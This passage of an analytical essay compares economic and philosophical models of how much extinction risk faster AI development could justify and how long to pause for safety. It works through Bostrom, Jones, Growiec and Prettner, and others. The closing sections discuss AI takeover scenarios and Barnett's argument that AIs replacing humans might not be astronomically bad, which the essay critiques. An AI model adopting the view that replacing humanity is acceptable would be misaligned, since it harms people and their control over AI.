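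In the models so far, people can launch at any time, and safety improves at a steady rate. In a more elaborate version, Bostrom separates the years before anyone can build the system from a deliberate pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of that pause, because researchers would then have the actual system to study, could test it under controlled conditions, and might use it to help with the research. Progress would slow later as they ran out of easy problems.

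In his first scenario, the system is available today. The risk then falls by 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year from then on. It falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years. The other assumptions are the same as in the last row of the previous table.

| Death rate during the pause | Pause if risk is now 20% | Pause if risk is now 50% | Pause if risk is now 80% |
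|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Doubles | 7 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Falls to one in 1,400 a year | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years |
| The same fall, with discounting at 1.5% | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |

The figures 1.3 and 6.3 years recur because Bostrom assumes that safety work slows down at those points. It makes sense to end the pause when fast progress ends, but nobody knows when that will be. The model therefore supports pausing early on, when safety work is most productive, but provides no evidence that 1.3 years is the right length.

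The lower the death rate, the longer the pause. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, because most of them could expect to live to see it. But he thinks a sudden change in the death rate around that time would more likely be an increase. Systems slightly short of superintelligence could help people make biological weapons or start a war, whereas new medicines would need years of trials before they saved many lives.

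When Bostrom also lets people choose how soon the system arrives, the best plan is often to build it quickly and then pause before launching it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the system is five years away, safety improves by 5% a year in the meantime, and the risk starts at 20%. If they could, people should build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, launching it 3.7 years earlier than it would otherwise have been available.

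In the model, the only downside of hurrying is losing the safety work that would have been done in the skipped years. This assumption favors hurrying, because if developers hurry because they are racing each other, the same race will make it hard for any of them to pause. Bostrom himself describes the leading developer's advantage as a small number of months, which would allow a pause of four months but probably not one of 1.3 years.

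The last addition is safety testing. People no longer know how dangerous the system is, and its risk is equally likely to be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. They test the system each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 90% risk will usually fail, but such tests barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

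In the scenario with the system five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%, because people can release a system early if it keeps passing. People are better off with testing in both scenarios, provided that whoever decides is willing to act on a failed test. Even with testing, the best policy in either scenario carries roughly a one-in-six chance of killing everyone.

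### What Bostrom does and doesn't claim

In the working paper, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the forum version of the paper, he writes only that this "becomes plausible". He leaves out future generations, although he argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if those generations count. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as digital minds with moral status.

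Nor does he recommend a policy, since nobody can simply choose a launch date and attempts to delay one have other effects. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire:

- If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more.
- Development may move to less scrupulous developers, to less cooperative countries, or into military programmes exempt from the rules.
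- Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends.
- Enforcement may require a control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism.
- A temporary pause may harden into a permanent ban.

How likely these are depends on who pauses. The leading developer can pause without a regulator while it is ahead, and its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer than it should, and if it exempts national security, it could push AI work into the military. A strictly enforced international ban might avoid that problem, but it is more likely to become permanent.

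These dangers are real, but Bostrom doesn't estimate their probabilities or give a comparable list of ways hurrying could backfire. His warning that a badly run pause could do more harm than good is therefore a judgment that the models neither support nor contradict.

### The objections

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's conclusion reckless. He calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom answer anyone who objects to the recommendations by saying that they aren't his and that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström argues that a researcher is also responsible for which view he analyses first, particularly if a catastrophe could come before he gets to the other one.

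Bostrom puts the restriction in his subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, but often omits it when he states his results. In the abstract he writes that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", without adding that this holds only if nobody cares about future generations. One forum commenter expected people to quote the paper as general support for speeding up AI, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

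In a similar dispute, a reader wrote that the simple model makes a risk of up to 97% acceptable, and pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom allows "risk" to mean the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the model also makes it acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, but the reader argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to a 97% chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could have children.

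He replied that it would be highly misleading to say the model shows that such a risk is acceptable. It shows only that launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk is below that level. It leaves out much else that matters, which is why there are later models. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. The reader accepted the correction about the 97%, but pointed out that the argument applies equally to whatever risk remains in the later models.

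The reader has the stronger argument here. The working paper's table of these thresholds is titled "Acceptable AI-risk", so Bostrom used the word before the reader did. Bostrom is right that there may be a moral difference between killing and allowing a risk, but nothing in his models could represent it.

Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom leaves out people's concern for future generations. Bostrom measures almost everything in quality-adjusted years of life. He does consider that people also care about others, but concludes that this roughly cancels out, because grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren would hurry for their grandparents'.

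Häggström also doubts that people want what the models assume. Suppose people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He guesses that most would not answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would find the question absurd. One could reply that they are confused and would accept the risk if they thought it through. Häggström calls that reply paternalistic, and he rejects it when the risk is a 95% chance that everyone dies.

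He has no survey to support this guess, but Bostrom also has little evidence on the point. The power of 0.74 comes from research on how people value different lengths of life, and applying it to centuries is an extrapolation. It also implies that people would accept a 39% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, which few would knowingly do.

Bostrom has some evidence that people keep wanting more life. In a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. This is partly why he rejects the view that a life is complete at about seventy and further years add little. If that view were right, the best launch date would be significantly later.

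This is good evidence against the full cup, but it also counts against the assumption that life after the launch would be twice as good. Someone who would give up at most one month of life in twelve for excellent health values life in excellent health at most about 9% more than life in their present health. The rest of the doubling would have to come from something other than health, such as wealth or freedom from work.

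The commenter who expected people to quote the paper in support of faster AI development also complained that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own wishes and has a planner decide when to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the trade-offs can still inform it. That's a fair reply for a single patient, but AI development affects eight billion people, and they don't all want it.

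### If long lives come late, or not at all

Most of the benefit in these models comes from the assumption that life expectancy jumps immediately to 1,400 years. The table below changes only that assumption. It uses Bostrom's formulas for a choice between launching now and never launching, with no improvement in the quality of life.

| What success brings | Break-even risk, no discounting | Break-even risk, discounting at 3% |
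|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, starting at once | 97% | 44% |
| 1,400 years, but the treatments take 20 years to arrive | 95% | 21% |
| A 10% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise no change | 77% | 7% |
| 60 years instead of 40 | 33% | 15% |

Without discounting, a high risk can be justified even if life extension is quite doubtful, because a one-in-ten chance of 1,400 years is worth a lot when the alternative is 40. With discounting at 3%, the same doubt lowers the break-even risk to 7%. A better quality of life can make up much of the difference. If superintelligence gave people only 60 years but made those years twice as good, the break-even risk in the last row would rise from 15% to 58%. For anyone who discounts, the case for taking a large risk therefore depends mainly on how much better life would become.

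The delay of 20 years is plausible. Bostrom himself doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, since medicines need long trials and then more time to reach people around the world. Yet in his models the death rate falls to one in 1,400 on the day of a successful launch. A superintelligence would presumably discover treatments much faster, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute them.

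The best length of wait depends more on the assumed life expectancies than the break-even risk does. Without discounting, if the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months when success brings 1,400 years of life and remaining life expectancy is otherwise 40 years. If success brings only 60 years, the best wait is nearly 11 years. If success still brings 1,400 years but ordinary medicine raises everyone's remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the best wait is 6.6 years.

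The short waits also depend on too high a death rate, a simpler problem that remains even if superintelligence does everything Bostrom hopes. In his models, 2.5% of the people now alive die in each year of waiting, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to less than 0.8% a year. The rates differ because he converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant yearly risk of death, while in reality most people are young and will die old. With the real death rate in the formula, the eight-month wait becomes about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the best wait in this case is still years long.

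## How much risk could faster economic growth justify?

People expect superintelligence to make them much richer, as well as to lengthen their lives. Bostrom's models treat wealth only as part of a general improvement in the quality of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large a chance of extinction faster economic growth would justify. His answer ranges from about 2% to well over 90%, depending on his assumptions. Most of that range comes from his assumption about how quickly extra money stops making life better.

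### How long to run the AI

Jones imagines a planner who decides for everybody and wants total welfare to be as high as possible. The planner controls an AI and chooses for how many years, T, to run it. While it runs, consumption per person (what people spend on goods and services) grows at a rate g, but each year also brings a chance d that everyone dies. When the AI stops, so does growth. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. The planner then picks T to maximize

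e^(−dT) × u(c), where c = c0 × e^(gT).

The first factor is the chance of survival, c0 is today's consumption, and u(c) is the utility, or welfare, of a year of life at consumption c. Being dead has a utility of zero. Population size and the discount rate cancel out because they scale the gains and losses equally.

Each further year of running the AI raises consumption by g and adds a chance d of losing everything. The planner should therefore stop when

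v(c) = g/d,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts v at about six for Americans today. Economists typically value the life of a 40-year-old at around $10 million, which is $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, and average consumption is about $40,000. If AI raises growth to 10% and carries a yearly risk of 1%, then g/d is ten. The planner should run it until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

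How rich that is depends on the curvature of utility, a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. (Economists also call it the coefficient of relative risk aversion, since people with more curved utility turn down more gambles with money.) If c is a multiple of today's consumption, and a year of life is worth six today, Jones's formulas for utility become:

- curvature 1, or logarithmic utility: 6 + ln c
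- curvature 2: 7 − 1/c
- curvature 3: 6.5 − 1/(2c²)

All three equal six at today's consumption. With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, they lead to very different decisions.

| Curvature | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

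The one-in-three gamble in the first row also depends heavily on the yearly risk. If that risk is 2%, g/d is five, which is below six, so the planner should never switch the AI on, whatever the curvature. At 1.5%, a planner with logarithmic utility would run the AI for just under seven years and accept a total risk of about 10%. Jones says he made up the figures of 1% and 2%, so the 33% is an illustration, not an estimate of the risk people should accept.

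### Why curvature decides the answer

One can also calculate the break-even risk for a given rise in consumption without specifying a yearly risk. Since life today has a value of six, the break-even risk is 1 − 6/u(c), where u(c) is the value of life at the new consumption level c.

| Consumption after success | Curvature 1 | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 10% | 8% | 6% |
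| 10 times | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| 55 times | 40% | 14% | 8% |
| 1,000 times | 54% | 14% | 8% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 14% | 8% |

With curvature 2, utility can never exceed 7. Doubling consumption raises it from 6 to 6.5, half of the largest possible gain. Even unlimited consumption therefore justifies a risk of only 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. With curvature 3, maximum utility is 6.5 and the largest justifiable risk is about 8%. Logarithmic utility has no maximum, so a large enough increase in consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction.

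For any curvature above 1, the ceiling is 1/(1 + (curvature − 1) × v), where v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. If v were three instead of six, the ceiling at curvature 2 would be 25%. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, gives about 1.5 as the curvature that researchers measure, which would also put the ceiling at 25% if v were six.

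Jones prefers curvatures above 1, partly because he finds it unappealing to accept near-certain extinction for infinite consumption. That is reasonable, but the measurements come from people choosing between ordinary incomes, and nobody has observed a choice involving a thousandfold increase. The economist Philip Trammell also has a good argument against a fixed maximum on how good a life can be, which Houlden reports in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension*. An infinitely rich person a thousand years ago couldn't buy antibiotics or a telephone, so the best life that money can buy improves as people invent things. An AI that invents many things might therefore raise the maximum. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects more broadly that a goal stated only as consumption, total utility or survival leaves unspecified much of what would make life good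 after such a change.

Curvature also implies that rich and poor people should disagree about AI. With curvature 2, someone on half the average American consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own consumption, and the ceiling on acceptable risk rises from 14% to 29%. Jones expects people in poor countries to accept more risk for this reason. His formula can't be used to estimate how much more, though, because with curvature 2 it implies that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Many people live on less than that and want to go on living. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones also pointed out that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person.

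### Ordinary growth and longer lives

These ceilings assume that without AI, consumption stays constant. In his second model, Jones compares AI with a more realistic baseline, in which consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The planner now adopts AI permanently or not at all, and the transition risk comes all at once. Jones discounts the future so that, after allowing for births and deaths, welfare counts for 2% less with each year. The break-even risks are as follows (the first row uses a curvature of 1.01).

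| Curvature | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Unlimited consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Ordinary growth lowers the highest acceptable risk from 14% to 7% if curvature is 2, and from 8% to 2.6% if it is 3, because people who will become much richer anyway have less to gain from AI and more to lose.

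Longer lives raise the break-even risk again, because they avoid diminishing returns. A year of life can't be worth more than seven, but people can have more years. In Jones's words, lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". If the death rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years, and the discount rate on future welfare falls from 2% to 1.5%. A constant stream of good years is then worth 1/0.015, or 67, instead of 1/0.02, or 50. That justifies a risk of 1 − 50/67, or 25%, even if no one becomes richer. With curvature 2 and ordinary growth of 2%, halving the death rate gives a break-even risk of 26%, so faster growth contributes only three of the 29 percentage points in the table.

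Bostrom's acceptable risk of 97% also comes from longer lives. He assumes that people live 35 times as long and applies no discounting. So the largest risks that Jones or Bostrom finds acceptable depend on medicine extending life, unless extra money loses value as people get richer much more slowly than most economists assume. Both assume that the death rate falls as soon as AI succeeds.

Jones's model keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate also makes the population grow faster. The 25% doesn't depend on counting those extra people, because someone who cares only about their own life and discounts it at 1% a year gets the same figure. But how one counts extra people matters a great deal if AI also changes the birth rate. When harsimony assumed that AI would raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk was 52% if every extra person counted fully, and 8% in a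 version where extra people counted for less and less.

Jones's models, like Bostrom's, treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower all of these figures.

### Pausing for safety

Houlden returned to Jones's first model and let consumption grow at 2% a year whenever the AI is off. With nearly logarithmic utility, AI growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. With more curved utility, it is no longer worth switching the AI on. The effect is smaller if AI brings 30% growth, because 2% is small by comparison.

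Houlden also modelled a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, with AI growth of 30%. The pause increased welfare only when curvature was low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell by the larger amount. It raised the value of the future by 3.27% in the best case and lowered it by around 0.4% in others. A pause can remove little risk because his planner can switch the AI off, and with high curvature would run it for only a few years anyway. His results for the best length of pause are less reliable, because in August 2025 he reported a mistake in the code behind them. He said the corrected results include worthwhile pauses that are missing from his published table.

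The case for waiting is much stronger when nobody can switch the AI off and the whole risk comes at the start, as in Jones's second model. Suppose curvature is 2, launching today carries a 20% risk, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If AI brings 10% growth but doesn't lengthen lives, Jones's formulas imply a wait of about 30 years, until the risk is below 1%. If it also halves the death rate, the best wait is about 13 years and the risk at launch is about 5%. With the same initial risk and safety progress, Bostrom's first waiting model gave a wait of eight months. The wait is longer in Jones's model because people keep getting richer in the meantime and success adds much less to their lives than the extra 1,360 years in Bostrom's.

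Slowing research gains less time than one might expect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for how long AI takes to reach a given capability when developers spend a constant share of growing resources on research. If resources double every year and progress is proportional to spending, halving the research share delays a milestone that was five years away by only about one year, because a year's growth makes up for the cut.

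### Much lower estimates

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) repeat the exercise for AI that automates all human work and reach far more cautious conclusions. In their main case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and the curvature is 1.5. They find that a planner should accept a one-off extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If extinction were certain to follow eventually, the planner should go ahead only if extinction were at least 196 years away.

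Their results are even more sensitive to curvature than Jones's. At a curvature of 0.7, any risk short of certainty is acceptable in the main case, while at 2 the highest acceptable risk is about one in 87,000.

Much of this caution comes from the value placed on a year of life and has little to do with curvature. Jones fits his formula to the estimate that a year of life is worth six times yearly consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum people need to survive, and set utility to zero at that minimum. Their published results fit a present-day consumption of about 47,000 times the minimum, apparently average consumption in dollars with the minimum set at one dollar a year. The third column of the table below gives the value of a year of life that this implies. The last column keeps their growth and discount rates but uses Jones's value of six.

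| Curvature | Their break-even risk | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Break-even risk if a year is worth six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

Nobody behaves as if a year of life were worth 430 years of consumption, let alone 47,000. The 0.28% figure is therefore a poor guide to the risk that faster growth would justify, and roughly 16% fits the paper's other assumptions better. The main results also leave out longer lives, and including them would raise the justifiable risk further.

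### Paying to reduce the risk

If AI is coming anyway, we still have to decide how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses the same value of $10 million for a life. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3%, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity.

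In the model, people spend money over ten years to reduce a risk that arrives at the end. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life,

where effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more, and the value of life is the value of a person's remaining years in years of consumption. In Jones's main case the risk is 1%, spending can eliminate at most half of it, and a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that half. He finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. This counts only people now alive.

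The weakest assumption is how effective the spending would be, because nobody has measured it. If the money worked a fifth as well as Jones assumes, the best amount to spend would be zero. Jones therefore runs ten million simulations, with risks between 0% and 2% and a wide range of values for effectiveness. On average, the best amount to spend is 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% is best in 65% of the simulations, and spending nothing is best in 33%.

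Even 1% of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. That estimate is old, but with a gap this large, Jones's conclusion that we spend too little would hold even if there were big errors in his assumptions. It's less clear that safety researchers could use hundreds of billions of dollars well at short notice, and we can't learn that from his simulations.

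### Adopting the technology gradually

Jones's planner has no way to learn how dangerous AI is before deciding. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a planner who can introduce a new technology one sector at a time and learn while doing so. The technology may or may not cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some of those sectors can't go back to the old technology. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen.

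A sector should adopt the technology when the extra output it would gain this year exceeds its expected loss from a disaster. That loss is the chance that the disaster comes this year, times the chance that the sector is then stuck with the technology, times the discounted value of everything it would lose. If every sector could always switch back, this loss would be zero and there would be no reason to wait. Irreversible harm therefore makes caution worthwhile, even though the planner in this model is not risk-averse.

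In their example, the chance that a disaster is coming is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it, and the yearly damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the planner's estimate of the chance that one is coming has fallen from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Sectors with little to lose switch to the technology first, and the rest follow at an accelerating rate.

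| Growth with the new technology (old technology: 2%) | First sectors switch after | All sectors have switched after |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | about 18 years | about 40 years |
| 3.8% a year | about 9 years | almost 60 years |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that brings faster growth takes longer to spread everywhere. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth also means faster-growing damage. Waiting also loses little when output grows almost as fast as people discount it, because a benefit that arrives a few years late keeps most of its value. These reasons for delay apply only in sectors where the damage would exceed what the technology produces. In other sectors, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

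The figure of almost 60 years depends on the growth rate of 3.8% being very close to the discount rate of 4%. The model breaks down if growth reaches the discount rate, so it can't represent the growth of 10% or 30% that Jones, and Growiec and Prettner, consider. It also assumes that the planner learns about the dangers equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people mostly discover the dangers through use, they learn less by waiting, and trying the technology in a few sectors may be better, as Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge.

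Gradual adoption limits the damage only if the damage depends on how many sectors use the technology. That is plausible for disinformation or cyberattacks, but a superintelligence trying to kill everyone might succeed even if only one company ran it. The model therefore supports a slow rollout of systems whose failures stay local, but it gives little guidance on whether to build the most dangerous ones.

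Private firms would adopt faster than the planner because they bear only part of the damage. A tax could correct this if each sector's rate reflected the damage its firms ignore. A single rate can slow adoption but can't change the order in which sectors adopt, which may be wrong if the most harmful uses are also the most profitable. In that case, regulators could do better by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe. Competition makes the problem worse in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two rival developers in which developers who worry most about a rival's poor safety standards have the strongest reason to race.

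Everyone in Jones's models also gets the same share of the growth. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) instead models a household that may lose its income to the owners of AI even while the world as a whole gets richer. The household can veto AI development, but doing so permanently cuts its consumption. If it is risk-averse enough, it uses the veto even when the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. If it could buy shares in AI that ordinary people can't buy now, such as founders' stakes, it would allow development that is worthwhile overall. The model gives being dead a higher utility than any level of consumption, so it shows that highly curved utility can turn people against AI through the risk of poverty alone, without any fear of extinction.

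## What changes if future generations count?

Bostrom's 2026 models count only people now alive, and Jones's planner discounts the future so steeply that someone born 500 years from now hardly matters. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considers what follows if every possible future person matters as much as we do. He argues that this favors caution, although it at first seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible.

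### The lives lost by waiting

Stars give off energy whether or not anyone uses it. An advanced civilization could use that energy to support people, so for every year before humanity can settle other star systems, some people who could have lived never will. Bostrom estimates how many for the Virgo Supercluster, the huge group of galaxies that includes ours. He makes one estimate for biological people and another for minds that run on computers powered by the stars. For the second, he divides the 10^42 operations a second that one star might support by the 10^17 or fewer that a human brain needs.

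| | Biological people | Minds on computers |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| People each star could support at once | 10^10 | 10^25 |
| Possible lives lost per century of delay | 10^23 | 10^38 |
| Possible lives lost per second of delay | over 10^13 | about 10^29 |

The figures treat a life as lasting about a century, or roughly three billion seconds. Even on the lower estimate, one second of delay loses over ten trillion possible lives, more than a thousand times the number of people now alive. A utilitarian, who thinks we should bring about as much welfare as possible, therefore seems to have an overwhelming reason to hurry. Bostrom adds that many other people should see the same reason, as long as they think that the value of good lives adds up and that a good life counts the same whenever somebody lives it.

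### Why the same stakes favour caution

Humanity might also die out before it reaches the stars. Let V be the value that a settled supercluster would produce each year, and T the number of years it would last. Waiting d years loses d × V. If the wait lowers the chance of extinction by Δ, it gains Δ × T × V on average. V appears on both sides and cancels, so waiting is worthwhile when

Δ > d/T.

(The exact condition is slightly easier to meet, because the delay costs nothing if humanity dies out anyway.)

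Bostrom points out that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades. He says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He doesn't write out the formula, but it gives 10 million years if T is a billion. He advises utilitarians to disregard speed and "Minimize existential risk!"

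Because V cancels, it makes no difference to the choice between speed and safety whether a second's delay costs 10^13 lives or 10^29. Those numbers matter only when one compares the future with something else, such as poverty today. The argument doesn't even need space travel. The Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years, so somebody who finds minds on computers absurd can still arrive at the same 10 million years. (Many writers now use the phrase "astronomical waste" for what extinction would lose, as the reference entry *Astronomical waste* points out, although Bostrom meant the cost of delay.)

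The result reverses if only existing people count. Bostrom first supposes that nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from space settlement. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of them, a loss he puts in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. But he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of breakthroughs that would keep some of us alive until then below, say, 1%. Those people could gain billions of years of life. Somebody who cares only about existing people therefore has to weigh the risk that these people die of old age against the risk that everyone dies at once, and should put more emphasis on speed. Bostrom built his 2026 models around this trade-off.

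The table below shows how much the two views differ. The middle column uses the 2026 paper's simple count of the people who would die during the delay.

| Cut in extinction risk | Longest worthwhile delay if only people now alive count | Longest worthwhile delay if everyone counts for a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | about 13 years | 100 million years |
| 1 percentage point | about 15 months | 10 million years |
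| 0.1 percentage points | about 7 weeks | 1 million years |
| 1 in a million | about an hour | 1,000 years |

A year of safety work that removed ten percentage points of risk would be worthwhile on both views, but they differ on whether a decade of work that removed one point would be.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the longer view to argue against accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible so that humanity can spread through the cosmos. Accelerationists complain that each year of delay puts another galaxy out of our reach. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that if we go extinct, we could lose all of them. If a billion galaxies are within reach, each year of delay loses a billionth of the total. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would save 10 million galaxies on average, as many as we would lose in 10 million years of delay.

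This is a good reply to anyone who really is arguing from galaxies, but it doesn't answer someone who wants AI soon because their parents are ill. It also supports more delay than Hendrycks and colleagues ask for. They want developers to go slowly until existential risk is negligible, for example under 0.001% per century. On the galaxy arithmetic, removing even a one-off risk of 0.001% would justify waiting another 10,000 years. Hardly anyone would accept that, presumably because hardly anyone thinks the people who would die in the meantime matter so little.

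### What the argument needs

Bostrom argues that safety matters more than speed, but he doesn't establish that going slower is safer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes this common assumption explicit, estimating that delaying superintelligence by a year would lower the risk from AI by about 1% and raise the risk from natural disasters by 0.0001%. It also cites a risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war of about 1 in 1,000 per century, or 0.001% a year. The 1% is a guess, but the true figure could be far lower and still exceed the other two.

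For someone who counts future generations equally, even small risks during a delay matter far more than the starlight that goes unused. If the future would last a billion years, a year's delay wastes only a billionth of it, while the expected loss from an extra 0.001% of nuclear risk is 10,000 times as large. The pause itself might also go wrong, because humanity could lose most of its potential if the pause became a permanent ban. If a pause lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point but had a 1% chance of becoming permanent, the benefit would be roughly zero.

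The argument also assumes that the future would be good. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption, because people commonly think that present lives are worth living, and a civilization able to settle the stars could probably provide at least tolerable conditions. That seems reasonable for a civilization that wants to provide them, but not for a permanent dictatorship. Moderate doubts about how good the future would be don't change the choice between speed and safety, because V cancels out as long as it is positive, however small. If V were negative on average, extinction would no longer be a loss, and the argument would fail.

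Finally, distant lives have to count almost fully. Bostrom says the case against waste holds even with some discounting of the future, but his figure of 10 million years requires a discount rate very close to zero. At Jones's rate of 2% a year, a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk justifies a delay of only six months. It would justify a delay of 10,000 years only if the rate were no more than one in a million per year. Utilitarians usually reject this kind of discounting because they think a person's welfare matters equally whenever they live. But a high background risk, which the philosopher David Thorstad has emphasized, has a similar effect, because a civilization likely to perish soon anyway has a short future to protect.

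Even if one accepts all this, nobody can measure a change in risk as small as one in a billion or one in a million. People who follow Bostrom's rule will often have to guess whether an action raises or lowers the risk. Some philosophers also doubt that tiny probabilities of vast value should guide action.

### If AI minds carry the future's value

In Bostrom's higher estimate, nearly all future people are minds running on computers. He also defines existential risk by what happens to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include AI. This raises the question of what would be lost if AIs killed all humans and then filled the galaxies with happy AIs.

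Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, thinks that counting future generations undermines the usual case for delaying AI. An asteroid that wiped out complex life would end civilization on Earth for good. After an AI takeover, civilization would continue, though humans wouldn't control it and might not survive. Barnett argues that a consistent utilitarian doesn't care which species enjoys the welfare, so the billion-year stakes don't automatically apply to AI. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he separates the utilitarian wish for a cosmos full of happy beings from "human species preservationism", the wish for the human species in particular to continue. He suspects that many people who argue for delay in utilitarian terms are really preservationists.

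Barnett says he would regard the death of every human being as a devastating tragedy, though readers have taken him to mean that human extinction would be fine. He also says he doesn't want AI to replace him or anybody else by force. But he argues that extinction would not be astronomically bad in Bostrom's sense, because something valuable could continue. He says his own morality combines attachment to living people, especially his family and friends, with a more impartial concern for those who don't exist yet. He also accepts that one could make a utilitarian case for delay, for instance by arguing that AIs won't be conscious or that a takeover would cause immense suffering.

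After addressing the cosmic stakes, Barnett returns to people now alive. He assumes a 2% extinction risk that a ten-year pause would halve, so the pause would save 1% of humanity on average. But about 680 million people, or 8.3% of the population, would die during the pause, and he assumes that AI-driven medicine could have saved them. On these numbers, the pause would lose more of the people now alive than it would save, although, as in Bostrom's headcount, the result depends on the cures arriving immediately.

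The weaker step is the one that removes the cosmic stakes. Suppose a future run by AIs that had wiped us out would be worth, on average, a fraction q of a future run by people. Extinction then loses 1 − q of the future's value, and cutting its probability by one percentage point justifies a delay of (1 − q) × 10 million years. That is a million years if q is 0.9, and still 10,000 years if q is 0.999. The cosmic case for caution disappears only if the AIs' future would be almost exactly as valuable as ours, or more valuable. If it would be more valuable, the same arithmetic implies that our replacement would be a gain, which goes beyond Barnett's conclusion.

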